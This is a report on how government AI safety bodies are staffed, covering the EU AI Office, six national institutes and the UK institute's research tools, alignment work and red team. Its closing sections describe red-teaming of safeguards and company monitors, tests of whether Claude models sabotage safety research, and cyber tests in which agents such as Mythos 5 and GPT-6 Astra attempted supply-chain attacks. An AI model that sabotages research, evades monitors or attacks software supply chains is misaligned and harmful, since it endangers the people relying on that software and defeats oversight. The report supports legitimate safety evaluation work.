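The gap is smaller after tax and allowances. Staff who move to Brussels from abroad usually receive an extra 16% of basic pay, and they pay EU tax on their salary instead of national income tax. The Future of Life Institute estimated in 2024 that someone with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,670 a month, or €56,000 (£49,000) a year. A UK researcher on £65,000 keeps nearly the same amount, about £48,000, after income tax and national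 insurance. But someone with six years' experience could probably get a higher band in London, and a salary of £85,000 leaves about £60,000.

The office has no equivalent of the UK's technical allowance. Even its rare AD8 offers fall within the UK institute's second-lowest salary band before allowances. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

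### Headcount and staff origins

The office began as a reorganisation of a Commission unit that already worked on AI. Euronews (2024) reported that in May 2024 the office planned to have 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them, so about 60 must already have been in place.

| Date | Whole office | AI safety unit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | about 60 | no figure |
| December 2024 | about 85 | no figure |
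| Autumn 2025 | over 125 | no figure |
| June 2026 | over 140 | over 40 |
| July 2026 | 145 | 38 |

The last row comes from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Two days earlier, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had put the safety unit's staff at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave the June figures in a reply to an MEP, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The differences are small enough to come from a few arrivals and departures, or from counting trainees and staff on loan differently.

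The total of 145 overstates the office's capacity for testing models, because several of its six units promote AI rather than regulate it. The regulation and compliance unit has 34 people, which brings the two units that enforce the Act to 72, half the total. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety unit therefore has somewhere between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

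Recruitment has also fallen behind schedule. In autumn 2025 the office planned to add 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought its staff to about 160. The Commission has since proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. These are probably the same posts as the "approximately 40" in the July call.

The Commission does not seem to have published a breakdown of where the staff came from. If the 60 or so people from the original unit had all stayed, they would make up about 41% of the present office. The head of the office, Lucilla Sioli, has been an EU official since 1997, and the first head of the regulation unit, Kilian Gross, also came from the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

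The press has named only a few technical recruits. Transformer identifies three: Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, from the University of Oxford and RAND; Simon Möller from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. Transformer does not say whether Möller worked at Google DeepMind, and nobody at the office seems to have been publicly identified as a former employee of OpenAI or Anthropic. There could be some among the less visible staff, but low pay and the citizenship rule make it unlikely that there are many. At least two people moved from the office to the UK institute in 2025.

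### The search for a lead scientific adviser

Two senior posts were empty when the office opened in mid-2024, and both took a long time to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head until Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy, got the job in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The other vacancy was for a lead scientific adviser, who would guide the office's scientific work on general-purpose models, especially testing. The Commission first looked among existing officials. Petropoulos and Reddel, two researchers at a European think tank, objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials would have the right credentials, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader. The Commission found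 nobody suitable inside the EU institutions and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*.

Applications for the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor post closed in December 2024. Euronews reported that the post was still empty in May 2025 despite dozens of applications, and it was still empty that December. The job went to Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* links the appointment to the start of enforcement, which suggests a date around August 2026, about 20 months after applications closed.

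Abate studies systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous ones. Verification generally means proving mathematically how a system will behave, whereas testers of frontier models mostly run them many times and measure what happens. The appointment gives the office a serious scientist, but not one known for working inside a frontier lab.

### The scientific panel and other outside help

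The office can draw some of the experience it lacks from its Scientific Panel, 60 outside experts whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. They advise on how to test models and on which models pose systemic risks, and they can formally alert the office to a danger. The office can also appoint them to carry out evaluations.

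The nationality rule that limits the office's own recruitment does not apply to the panel. The panel can include at most three nationals of any country, but 13 of the 60 members on the European Commission's list come from outside the EU. At least three members are publicly known to have worked at AI companies: Miles Brundage, an American, and Jacob Hilton, who is British, at OpenAI, and Karl Tuyls, a Belgian, at Google DeepMind. The office's own staff seem to include no one with that background.

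Panel members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one while they serve, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The ban ends with their term, so a member could evaluate a company's model and then join the company. Abate was still on the panel's list in November 2026, which is an odd position for someone who also advises the office from the inside, though the list may be out of date.

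Most members have academic jobs, so the panel can't do the daily work of 60 employees. It is better suited to occasional questions, such as the loss-of-control incidents it discussed at a special meeting on 9 October. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

The office can also pay outside evaluators. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help assessing the risks of general-purpose models. It is unclear how much testing contractors now do for the office. Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the office may be competing for them with the UK institute and AI companies.

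### Criticism and the Commission's reply

In early 2024, before the EU AI Office was set up, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and other countries asked for reassurance that it would have enough staff, Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission replied that the EU's long-term budget for 2021–2027 contained no additional money for the office.

In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote that only about 30 of the office's 85 staff were working on the Act. He wanted more than 200 staff in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025, but they had 72 in July 2026. Voss also compared the office with the UK institute, which had over 150 staff. The comparison is fair for work on advanced models but makes the EU look slightly better staffed than it is, because the regulation unit also deals with ordinary products that contain AI. In autumn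 2026, Voss said that enforcement was still "not on the level" he wanted.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A larger staff might have noticed the break-in sooner, but the exemption for testing before release would have remained.

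Researchers disagree more about how to manage the staff shortage than about whether it exists. Chloé Touzet of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

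The Commission has responded by pointing to its technical staff, ENISA's support and the new posts. Virkkunen cited the first two when Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on models like Mythos. Even if Parliament and the member states approve the money and every new recruit joins the safety unit, the unit would have about 78 people in 2027, half of what Pour Demain recommends. But the call divides the recruits between the two enforcement units, and some will be lawyers and paralegals.

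## Staffing in Japan, Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and India

The institutes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, France and India are short of staff. The EU AI Office is also short of technical staff, but unlike them it can order a company to hand over a model. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, ten countries besides Britain have set up a body of this kind, often with British help. Britain's practice of recruiting senior researchers directly from AI companies has spread less, and none of the six institutes is publicly known to employ a former AI lab employee.

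These six governments mostly started with people who already worked for the state or a university. Japan and Korea each put their institute inside a public agency that hires some staff and borrows others. Singapore and Canada rely on researchers at universities and research institutes, and France and India try to connect organisations that keep their own staff.

### Japan's borrowed staff

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body that works on digital skills and cybersecurity and now also uses the English name Innovation Platform Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public organisations, including IPA, take part in the institute (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

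The most detailed description of jobs at the Japan AI Safety Institute is in its guide to recruitment and secondment, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). The staff are formally IPA employees. The institute had 35 staff in December 2025, 20 of them full-time. In April 2026, the government counted 31, including people who also had posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Some people may have left in between, or the two counts may treat part-timers differently.

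A company can lend an employee under a contract with IPA, which pays the company a salary set by IPA's own rules. Most secondees work full-time, but highly specialised people can work two or three days a week. The institute also pays some individual experts by the hour, and members of its working groups are unpaid.

If a Tokyo company pays an engineer ¥15 million a year and IPA's rate for the post is ¥9 million (both invented figures), the company loses ¥6 million a year by lending the engineer on full pay. The institute therefore has to offer companies something in return. In its guide, it promises that secondees will develop their skills, that companies will hear about new developments as far as confidentiality allows, and that companies will get priority when the institute needs seminar speakers. Full-time secondees return to their employer once a month to report and to find out what it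 needs.

A company that lends an employee to Japan's institute can still bid for the institute's contracts, except those the employee works on. The ethics lawyers who criticised the US Tech Force would probably dislike these arrangements. The conflict of interest is less serious in Japan for now because the institute mostly writes guidance. If it begins testing unreleased models, having a tester who reports to a technology company every month will be a much bigger problem.

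The director, Akiko Murakami, also works for a company, as chief data officer of the Sompo insurance group. She worked on AI at IBM in Japan from 1999 and moved to the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021. IBM is an AI company in a broad sense, but her work there did not give her experience of training the largest models, and Sompo is a user of AI. Two of the three deputy directors come from government. Kenji Hiramoto led data strategy at the Digital Agency and also runs a department at IPA, and Suguru Nishimura came through the communications ministry. The third, Satoshi Sekine, is a researcher in language processing.

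Staff below the institute's top leadership commonly hold two posts too. Kazuaki Nimura, its chief researcher and technology lead, also belongs to an AI group at IPA. He presented the institute's work on responding to AI incidents in *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026).

### Japan's plan to reach 200

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) concluded in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a paper on strengthening the country's AI Safety Institute, that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. The institute relied on the work of others and sometimes released it under its own name. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese language models, and the institute supplied it to other countries. The institute also paid outside companies, including the electronics company NEC, to build a tool that checks whether a model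 produces harmful output.

Japan's AI Safety Institute was not looking for backdoors or testing whether a model might deliberately malfunction or manipulate its users. The Cabinet Office thought a lack of people and money had left the institute producing only guides for companies. The industry ministry had reached a similar conclusion three months earlier in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026).

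In December 2025 the Japanese government was planning to double the staff of its AI safety institute "immediately" from about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. On 19 December a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called for 60 people, and on the same day Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, the size of the UK institute. The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower. It sets targets of 60 people in the financial year ending in March 2027 and 100 by the year ending in March 2029, with no date for 200.

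The government asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. They would bring the institute's staff from 31 to 44, leaving it 16 short of 60. Five would work on guidelines and related tasks for sectors such as health care, robotics and finance, three on administration, three on security, one on relations with foreign institutes, and one on surveying how people use AI. None of these jobs is mainly about testing models, so the institute will have to hire testers itself. The Cabinet Office says the institute's own hiring is concentrating on researchers and engineers.

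Money is no longer the main obstacle. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion for the expansion in its 2025 supplementary budget, 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's. At the Cabinet Office's exchange rate of about ¥200 to the pound, that is £44 million, or two-thirds of the UK institute's annual budget. But this is a one-off sum, and some of it pays another research institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

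Pay may be harder to fix. The party committee wanted the institute to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants, and more flexibly. The April roadmap sets targets for headcount but not for salaries. A government can double a staff of 30 with officials on loan, but one that wants 200 people on the British model will eventually have to decide whether to pay salaries close to Britain's.

### Korea's state laboratory

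South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. The new institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, with divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. The plan was to start with ten ETRI staff and some secondees and later add about 20 people, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*.

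Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that eight of the Korea AI Safety Institute's staff had come from ETRI, that the total should reach 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, and that observers already considered the staff too small for its job. It is unclear how close the institute is to 30 now. According to the institute's *AISI Career*, applicants go through ETRI's ordinary recruitment website, so new researchers join a laboratory that has a career structure and is much older than the institute.

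In June 2024, ETRI's president named Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the Korean internet company Naver, as a candidate to run the institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Naver trains its own large language models, so Ha would have brought some of the experience that the other directors lack. The government had just changed the rules to let state laboratories spend royalties from their technology on staff, which in effect removed the cap on researchers' salaries. ETRI stood to benefit most because it earns a lot of royalties.

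The job went instead to Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, whose three-year term ends in November 2027. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AISI Leadership* emphasises Kim's 30 years of experience in security and digital ethics. Ha joined the president's office in 2025 as senior secretary for AI. There is no sign that ETRI has used its freedom over pay to hire from a frontier lab.

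Korean companies take part from outside the institute. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the institute launched a consortium of 24 organisations at its opening, where the guests included the chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT and the heads of two university AI centres. Kim assured companies that the institute was not a regulator and would help them sell abroad. A consortium lets an institute ask a company's engineers for advice without paying them, but those engineers have little reason to point out their employer's weaknesses.

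The institute's position has since improved. Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives it a legal basis, according to the OECD. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim expected much more funding in 2026 and planned to spend it on testing capacity and partnerships with groups such as Scale AI. Scale AI is an American company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and Meta owns nearly half of it. Korea may therefore get its knowledge of frontier testing from a contractor with commercial ties to the companies it helps to test.

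*日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026. The Korean team presented its work on multimodal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with images or sound as well as text. Thirty people from the two countries attended, about as many as either institute planned to employ when it was founded.

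### Universities in Singapore and Canada

Singapore turned an existing centre into its national institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) opened in November 2022, a year before the UK institute, to work on technologies such as privacy protection. The government later gave it the national role, in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the media and telecoms industries, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

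The executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a professor of computing and an associate vice president at NTU, and heads the Digital Trust Centre. SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025) also lists a part-time secondment to Interpol and earlier posts running research centres on privacy and smart cities. Other senior staff seem to have similar careers. Chi Chi Hung, a senior principal research scientist, has more than 30 years of experience, including at universities and national research centres, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr. Chi Chi Hung*.

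The public record has no headcount or separate budget for Singapore's institute. Its host, the Digital Trust Centre, started with a grant of 50 million, probably in Singapore dollars (about US$36 million), although Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* gives the amount in US dollars. The centre's *About Us* lists building home-grown expertise in trust technologies among its aims. That suits a university, which can hire its own doctoral graduates, but training them takes years, and Singapore's public sector has no frontier lab for them to learn from.

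Canada's institute (also called CAISI, which was the US institute's abbreviation in 2025) is a small office in the federal innovation ministry. It handles policy and international relations, while other organisations do most of the research. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, describes two streams of research. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages one, in which independent researchers choose the questions. The government directs the other and has relied on the National Research Council, the federal research agency, for much of that work.

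The government gave the institute C$50 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Canadian AI Safety Institute*, and The Logic reported that C$27 million of it would go to CIFAR. Part of CIFAR's share helps Canada's three national AI institutes (Amii in Edmonton, Vector in Toronto and Mila in Montreal) hire staff scientists for safety research. If the government spreads the remaining C$23 million evenly over the five years, the ministry's office and the government's own projects will share C$4.6 million a year.

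The grants are small. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR's programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025. In February 2026, CIFAR committed another C$1 million to four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK institute. Each project receives up to C$165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). That would pay for a professor's time and perhaps two junior researchers, who all remain university employees.

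Canada has plenty of machine learning experts. Its three AI institutes have trained many researchers who now work at frontier labs, and some of their professors have worked in industry. But professors with grants choose what to study and publish when the work is ready, while pre-release testing has to happen just before a company launches a model. If a company offered a model for ten days, the UK institute could assign its own staff the same morning, but Canada's ministry would have to find researchers who were free that week, had signed confidentiality agreements and already had test software for the right risks.

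### Networks in France and India

France announced its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 without creating a new legal body. It brings together four existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry steer it jointly. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025), a government strategy document, calls INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain already had a similar institute.

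INESIA has no published headcount, and one would be hard to produce because its researchers are employed by its four members and many also do other work. The French Sénat reports that SGDSN was to gain 18 posts in the 2026 budget to cover all of the secretariat's work, including ANSSI. Even if all 18 had gone to INESIA, which is very unlikely, it would have grown by fewer people than Japan wants to hire in a year. Inria and LNE recruit separately and may have added staff of their own.

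Like Canada, which has Cohere, France has an independent start-up, Mistral AI, that trains its own large models and sells them internationally. Nobody seems to have publicly moved from Mistral to INESIA. INESIA has no jobs of its own, so a researcher who did move would presumably join Inria or another member on that body's usual terms.

India's institute has the loosest structure of the six. The government announced it in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub, with universities, research institutes and private companies as spokes that take on projects. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, participants in an earlier consultation favoured this structure and agreed that the institute should not have regulatory powers.

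The call for partners, which closed in June 2025, was open to start-ups, larger companies, government agencies, and academic and research institutions. Each partner has to set up its own "AI Safety Institute Cell" for its assigned work, according to fundsforNGOs. The partner therefore finds and employs the researchers, and the hub needs only enough people to choose and coordinate projects. An Indian AI company could in principle run a cell with its own engineers, which would bring in industry experience quickly, but the company would then be doing safety research in the government's name.

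It is unclear how many cells are active, how much money they get or who is in charge. India is also missing from the Japanese institute's July 2026 list of members of the international network of institutes, which includes the other five countries.

### The six in 2026

| Country | Host | Latest staff figure | Budget | Director | Who employs the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | IPA, a public agency | 31, including people with other posts | ¥8.8 billion one-off for expansion | Akiko Murakami, formerly IBM, now also at insurer Sompo | IPA, with staff on loan |
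| South Korea | ETRI, a state laboratory | No 2026 figure; about 30 planned | Sharp rise expected for 2026 | Kim Myung-joo, security professor | ETRI |
| Singapore | University centre at NTU | No figure | No separate figure | Lam Kwok Yan, computing professor | Mainly NTU |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | No figure | C$50 million over five years | Unclear | Universities, AI institutes and federal bodies |
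| France | None of its own | No figure | No separate figure | Unclear | The four member organisations |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | No figure | No figure | Unclear | Each partner |

None of the known directors in these six countries has worked at a frontier lab. The UK institute's directors hadn't either, but they had lab alumni directly below them. In the six countries, the people with recent industry experience are mostly secondees, consortium members and contractors.

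Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) sorts the world's institutes into three groups. Britain and the United States do evaluations inside government, France and the EU work through law, and Singapore, Canada and Korea rely on open-source tools and the research community. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to combine the best of all three. The grouping makes sense as a description of policy but leaves out some differences in staffing. France's institute, INESIA, is not a regulator and can't demand anything under the AI Act, and a Korean researcher on ETRI's payroll has a very different job from a Canadian professor with a grant.

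### Whether any of them has tested a model before release

No public record shows that any of the six institutes has tested a frontier model before release, alone or jointly. None of them received Anthropic's Mythos when the UK institute did.

Japan has come closest to arranging access to companies' models. Its institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited the prime minister. The two sides agreed to share information on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The published summary does not mention access to unreleased models. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to test new products from companies that have signed such memoranda for risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, but the institute must first build a test environment.

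The institutes test models together. Japan leads the international network's work on joint testing, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists joint tests with other countries among its projects. The network's first exercise, in which Singapore took part with the British and American institutes in 2024, used Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. Joint tests of this kind can't stop the release of a dangerous model, but they are good for comparing methods and for finding out whether a model is less safe in Japanese or Malay than in English, something the big labs may well neglect to check.

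### What borrowing gains and what it costs

Borrowing staff lets an institute start quickly. Korea's institute opened with staff whom ETRI already employed, and Singapore's had a director, offices and scientists before it was named an AI safety institute. Borrowing also saves money, because a partner organisation often pays the salaries and provides the computers. Researchers at ETRI or a university have more settled careers than someone on a 24-month appointment in London, so they have less reason to worry about pleasing a future employer.

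These careers don't include much practice at training the largest models or getting the most out of them. Testing a released model through its public interface teaches some of the second skill, and red-teaming can teach a lot about safeguards. But companies are less likely to offer unreleased models to an institute whose testers lack this practice, and without those models the institute is less attractive to people who have the practice.

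The Cabinet Office's explanation, that Japan lacks people and money, is incomplete. In its own table, the US institute had about 30 staff in 2024, one fewer than Japan's had in 2026, yet it had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The US institute's budget was about four times Japan's earlier allocation, it is close to the companies, and the companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the US government. It also had Paul Christiano, who had run an organisation that tested frontier models, and it hired most of its engineers for testing. It is impossible to say how much each of these advantages mattered, but Japan would gain none of them by doubling the number of officials on loan.

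A small country might reasonably decide it doesn't need the full British model. If the UK and US institutes share what they find, Singapore can concentrate on languages and local uses that those institutes would miss. But this plan depends on other governments. A country with no testers of its own would have had nothing to fall back on in September 2026, when even the UK institute briefly lost access to new models.

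Germany is now making the same choice. On 8 June 2026 its government formally decided to found an institute. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's beginnings as "virtual" and its scope as still unsettled. The paper makes a case for setting it up as a GmbH, a limited company that the state could own but that would have more freedom over salaries and hiring than a ministry does. That would be closer to the British approach than to INESIA's, though the change would achieve little if the company's pay still had to match the public sector's.

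## What researchers from AI companies changed in testing tools and research plans

When Jade Leung stepped back in September 2026, a Cabinet Office press release credited her with helping to build the UK institute's research capability and programme of work. That is probably true, but outsiders can't check it. They can more easily look at the institute's published work and find out who brought it, what those people had done before, and what happened to the work after they left. There is enough public record to do this for the institute's testing software, alignment research and red team, but only the alignment research can clearly be traced to a frontier lab.

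### Inspect

The institute released the code for Inspect, its evaluation software, in April 2024, according to AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

A test in Inspect has three parts:

- The dataset is a list of samples. Each has an input, such as a question or a task, and usually a target, such as the correct answer.
- The solver is the procedure for getting an answer out of the model. It may simply pass on the question, or it may tell the model to reason step by step, give it a command line to work with, and let it try again after a mistake.
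- The scorer compares the answer with the target. It can look for the right letter in a multiple-choice test or ask another model to mark an essay.

In an invented example, a dataset contains 50 hacking tasks, and the model has to find a hidden password in each. The model finds 4 with a solver that only asks the question and 23 with a solver that lets it run commands and retry. The dataset and the scorer are the same both times, so almost all of the rise from 8% to 46% must come from the solver. Testers can therefore improve elicitation without rewriting the test. They can also run the same test on models from different companies.

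Inspect's main developer, J.J. Allaire, came from statistical software rather than an AI company. He founded RStudio, now called Posit, whose programs many statisticians use to analyse data, and in the 1990s he created ColdFusion, an early tool for building websites. Like Inspect, these tools have to let people combine small parts in ways the developer didn't foresee. OpenAI had published its own evaluation framework in March 2023, so the institute could learn from the company's approach without hiring anyone who had worked there.

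The institute has since added to Inspect, releasing dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024, a toolkit for running AI agents in isolated environments in August 2025, and more of its research software in June 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. One of them, METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Paul Christiano's research centre, moved its measurements of AI agents from its own platform to Inspect. METR had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before the institute existed, so it had the expertise to judge Inspect and already had a working alternative.

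Anyone can use the AI Security Institute's Inspect software and published tests, but *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, says the institute's work is too sensitive to publish in full. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between Europe and the United States, is therefore only partly right when it writes that the institute publishes its methods and findings on Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary.

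### Debate and safety cases

The link with a frontier lab is much clearer in alignment research. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published *AI safety via debate*. It addresses how to train AI systems on human judgements when the questions are too hard for people to know which answers to reward.

In a debate, two AI systems give competing answers to a question and take turns arguing in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. For example, the question might be whether a program of 100,000 lines contains a backdoor. One system says it doesn't. The other replies that line 41,206 sends users' passwords to an outside server. The judge can't read the whole program but can check that line and see whether the accusation is true. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the best strategy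 for both systems is to tell the truth.

The paper supported this with a theoretical result and a small experiment. In theory, a judge with limited time who hears a single answer can settle only questions whose answers are quick to check, a class known as NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class mathematicians believe is far larger. In the experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image chose them.

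Real debaters aren't perfect, and a dishonest one can exploit this by making an argument with a million steps, one of them wrong, without anyone knowing which. Every step the judge checks looks fine, and the honest debater can't find the mistake in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Irving worked on it at Google DeepMind and then at the institute.

| Date | Step | Irving's employer |
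|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Publishes *AI safety via debate* | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | Publishes a more efficient version of debate with DeepMind colleagues | Google DeepMind |
| April 2024 | Starts at the institute | UK institute |
| August 2024 | The institute announces a programme on safety cases | UK institute |
| May 2025 | The institute publishes its research agenda and a safety case based on debate | UK institute |
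| June 2025 | Publishes a version of debate meant to solve the obfuscation problem | UK institute |
| June 2026 | Launches Resolution, with debate among its research areas | Resolution |

Safety cases, the other half of this programme, are structured arguments that regulators have long required from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The idea did not come from AI companies. According to *Reflections on AISI*, the institute started its safety case team shortly after Irving arrived.

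The safety case of May 2025 combined the two ideas. It imagines an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. To show that the system is safe, the company would have to establish that:

1. training has made the system good at debate;
2. a system that is good at debate is mostly honest;
3. it stays honest while it is in use; and
4. the company can tolerate the occasional dishonest answer.

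Nobody can yet establish all four. The obfuscation problem undermines the second, for example. Writing the argument down was meant to reveal the gaps and give researchers a list of problems to solve.

Irving is a clear example of a researcher who carried a research programme from a company into government. Before Irving joined, the institute's technical work was mostly evaluations, Irving wrote in 2024. A year after the move, the institute's stated plan for aligning very advanced AI began with a method that Irving had helped invent at OpenAI. The first version of the June 2025 method also had co-authors from DeepMind.

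But debate was Irving's programme more than the companies'. According to Resolution, Irving's new nonprofit, debate is largely theoretical, while most of the labs' approaches to safety are purely experimental. The labs had published the idea but not pursued it very far. A professor with the same idea would probably have changed the institute's plans just as much as Irving did.

### The red team

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, a job advert online in July 2026, describes a red team with three groups. The misuse group attacks models' safeguards. The control group attacks the measures companies use to monitor their own AI systems. The alignment group looks for models that deceive their operators, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of a company's computers. All three report their findings to companies and governments.

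The publicly known leaders of this work did not come from frontier labs. Xander Davies, who runs the team, came from Harvard. Robert Kirk, acting head of the alignment group, finished a PhD at University College London in January 2025, according to MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*. His colleague Alexandra Souly studied at Cambridge and University College London and once worked as a software engineer at Microsoft.

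The researchers' work has still reached AI companies. Souly helped create AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, such as fraud, that take several steps. Leading models were surprisingly compliant, often without any trick to get around their safeguards. The institute says OpenAI and Anthropic have cited the test, and it tests new models on a version with unpublished tasks. The team also tried to bypass early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. CEPA reports that the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped people develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

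*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models as research assistants inside an imaginary AI company. In one test, the models had opportunities to sabotage safety research without being prompted to. In another, the researchers placed them partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. The tests address the same danger as the safety case of May 2025, so Irving, who advised most of the institute's teams, may have influenced the alignment group's choice of topic.

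Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research developed the idea of AI control in 2023. Work on it tests whether monitoring and restrictions would prevent a disaster even if a model were hostile. When the institute took up the idea, no company had such measures, so the institute's researchers had to invent defences and then attack them. By May 2026, according to *Reflections on AISI*, both OpenAI and Anthropic were running monitors, and that July the institute reported on its attacks against companies' real monitors. The institute and Redwood may deserve some of the credit for the companies' use of monitors, but the companies also had a growing need to supervise agents that write much of their code.

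Events have also put topics on the red team's agenda without a former lab employee having to raise them. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. One of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. On 28 September the red team published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than the company's earlier models.

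Lab experience probably matters more in the elicitation team, which is less visible. In May 2025 the team's AI agent had the best published score on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and the team was retraining models to bring out more of their abilities. These are the skills companies practise most. The institute doesn't name the team's members in its research agenda, so any influence from former lab staff there would be almost impossible to trace.

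### The alignment programme after Irving

Irving's departure, announced in May 2026, shows how much of the alignment programme depended on him. Two colleagues from the alignment team helped to found Resolution, and more were expected to follow. Resolution plans to continue the institute's theoretical work, including debate and the search for what it called asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will be honest if its training runs for long enough and certain assumptions hold.

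The UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with a statement from Irving. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects from more than 800 applications. The average grant was about £450,000. Some grants went to people outside the AI industry, including the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

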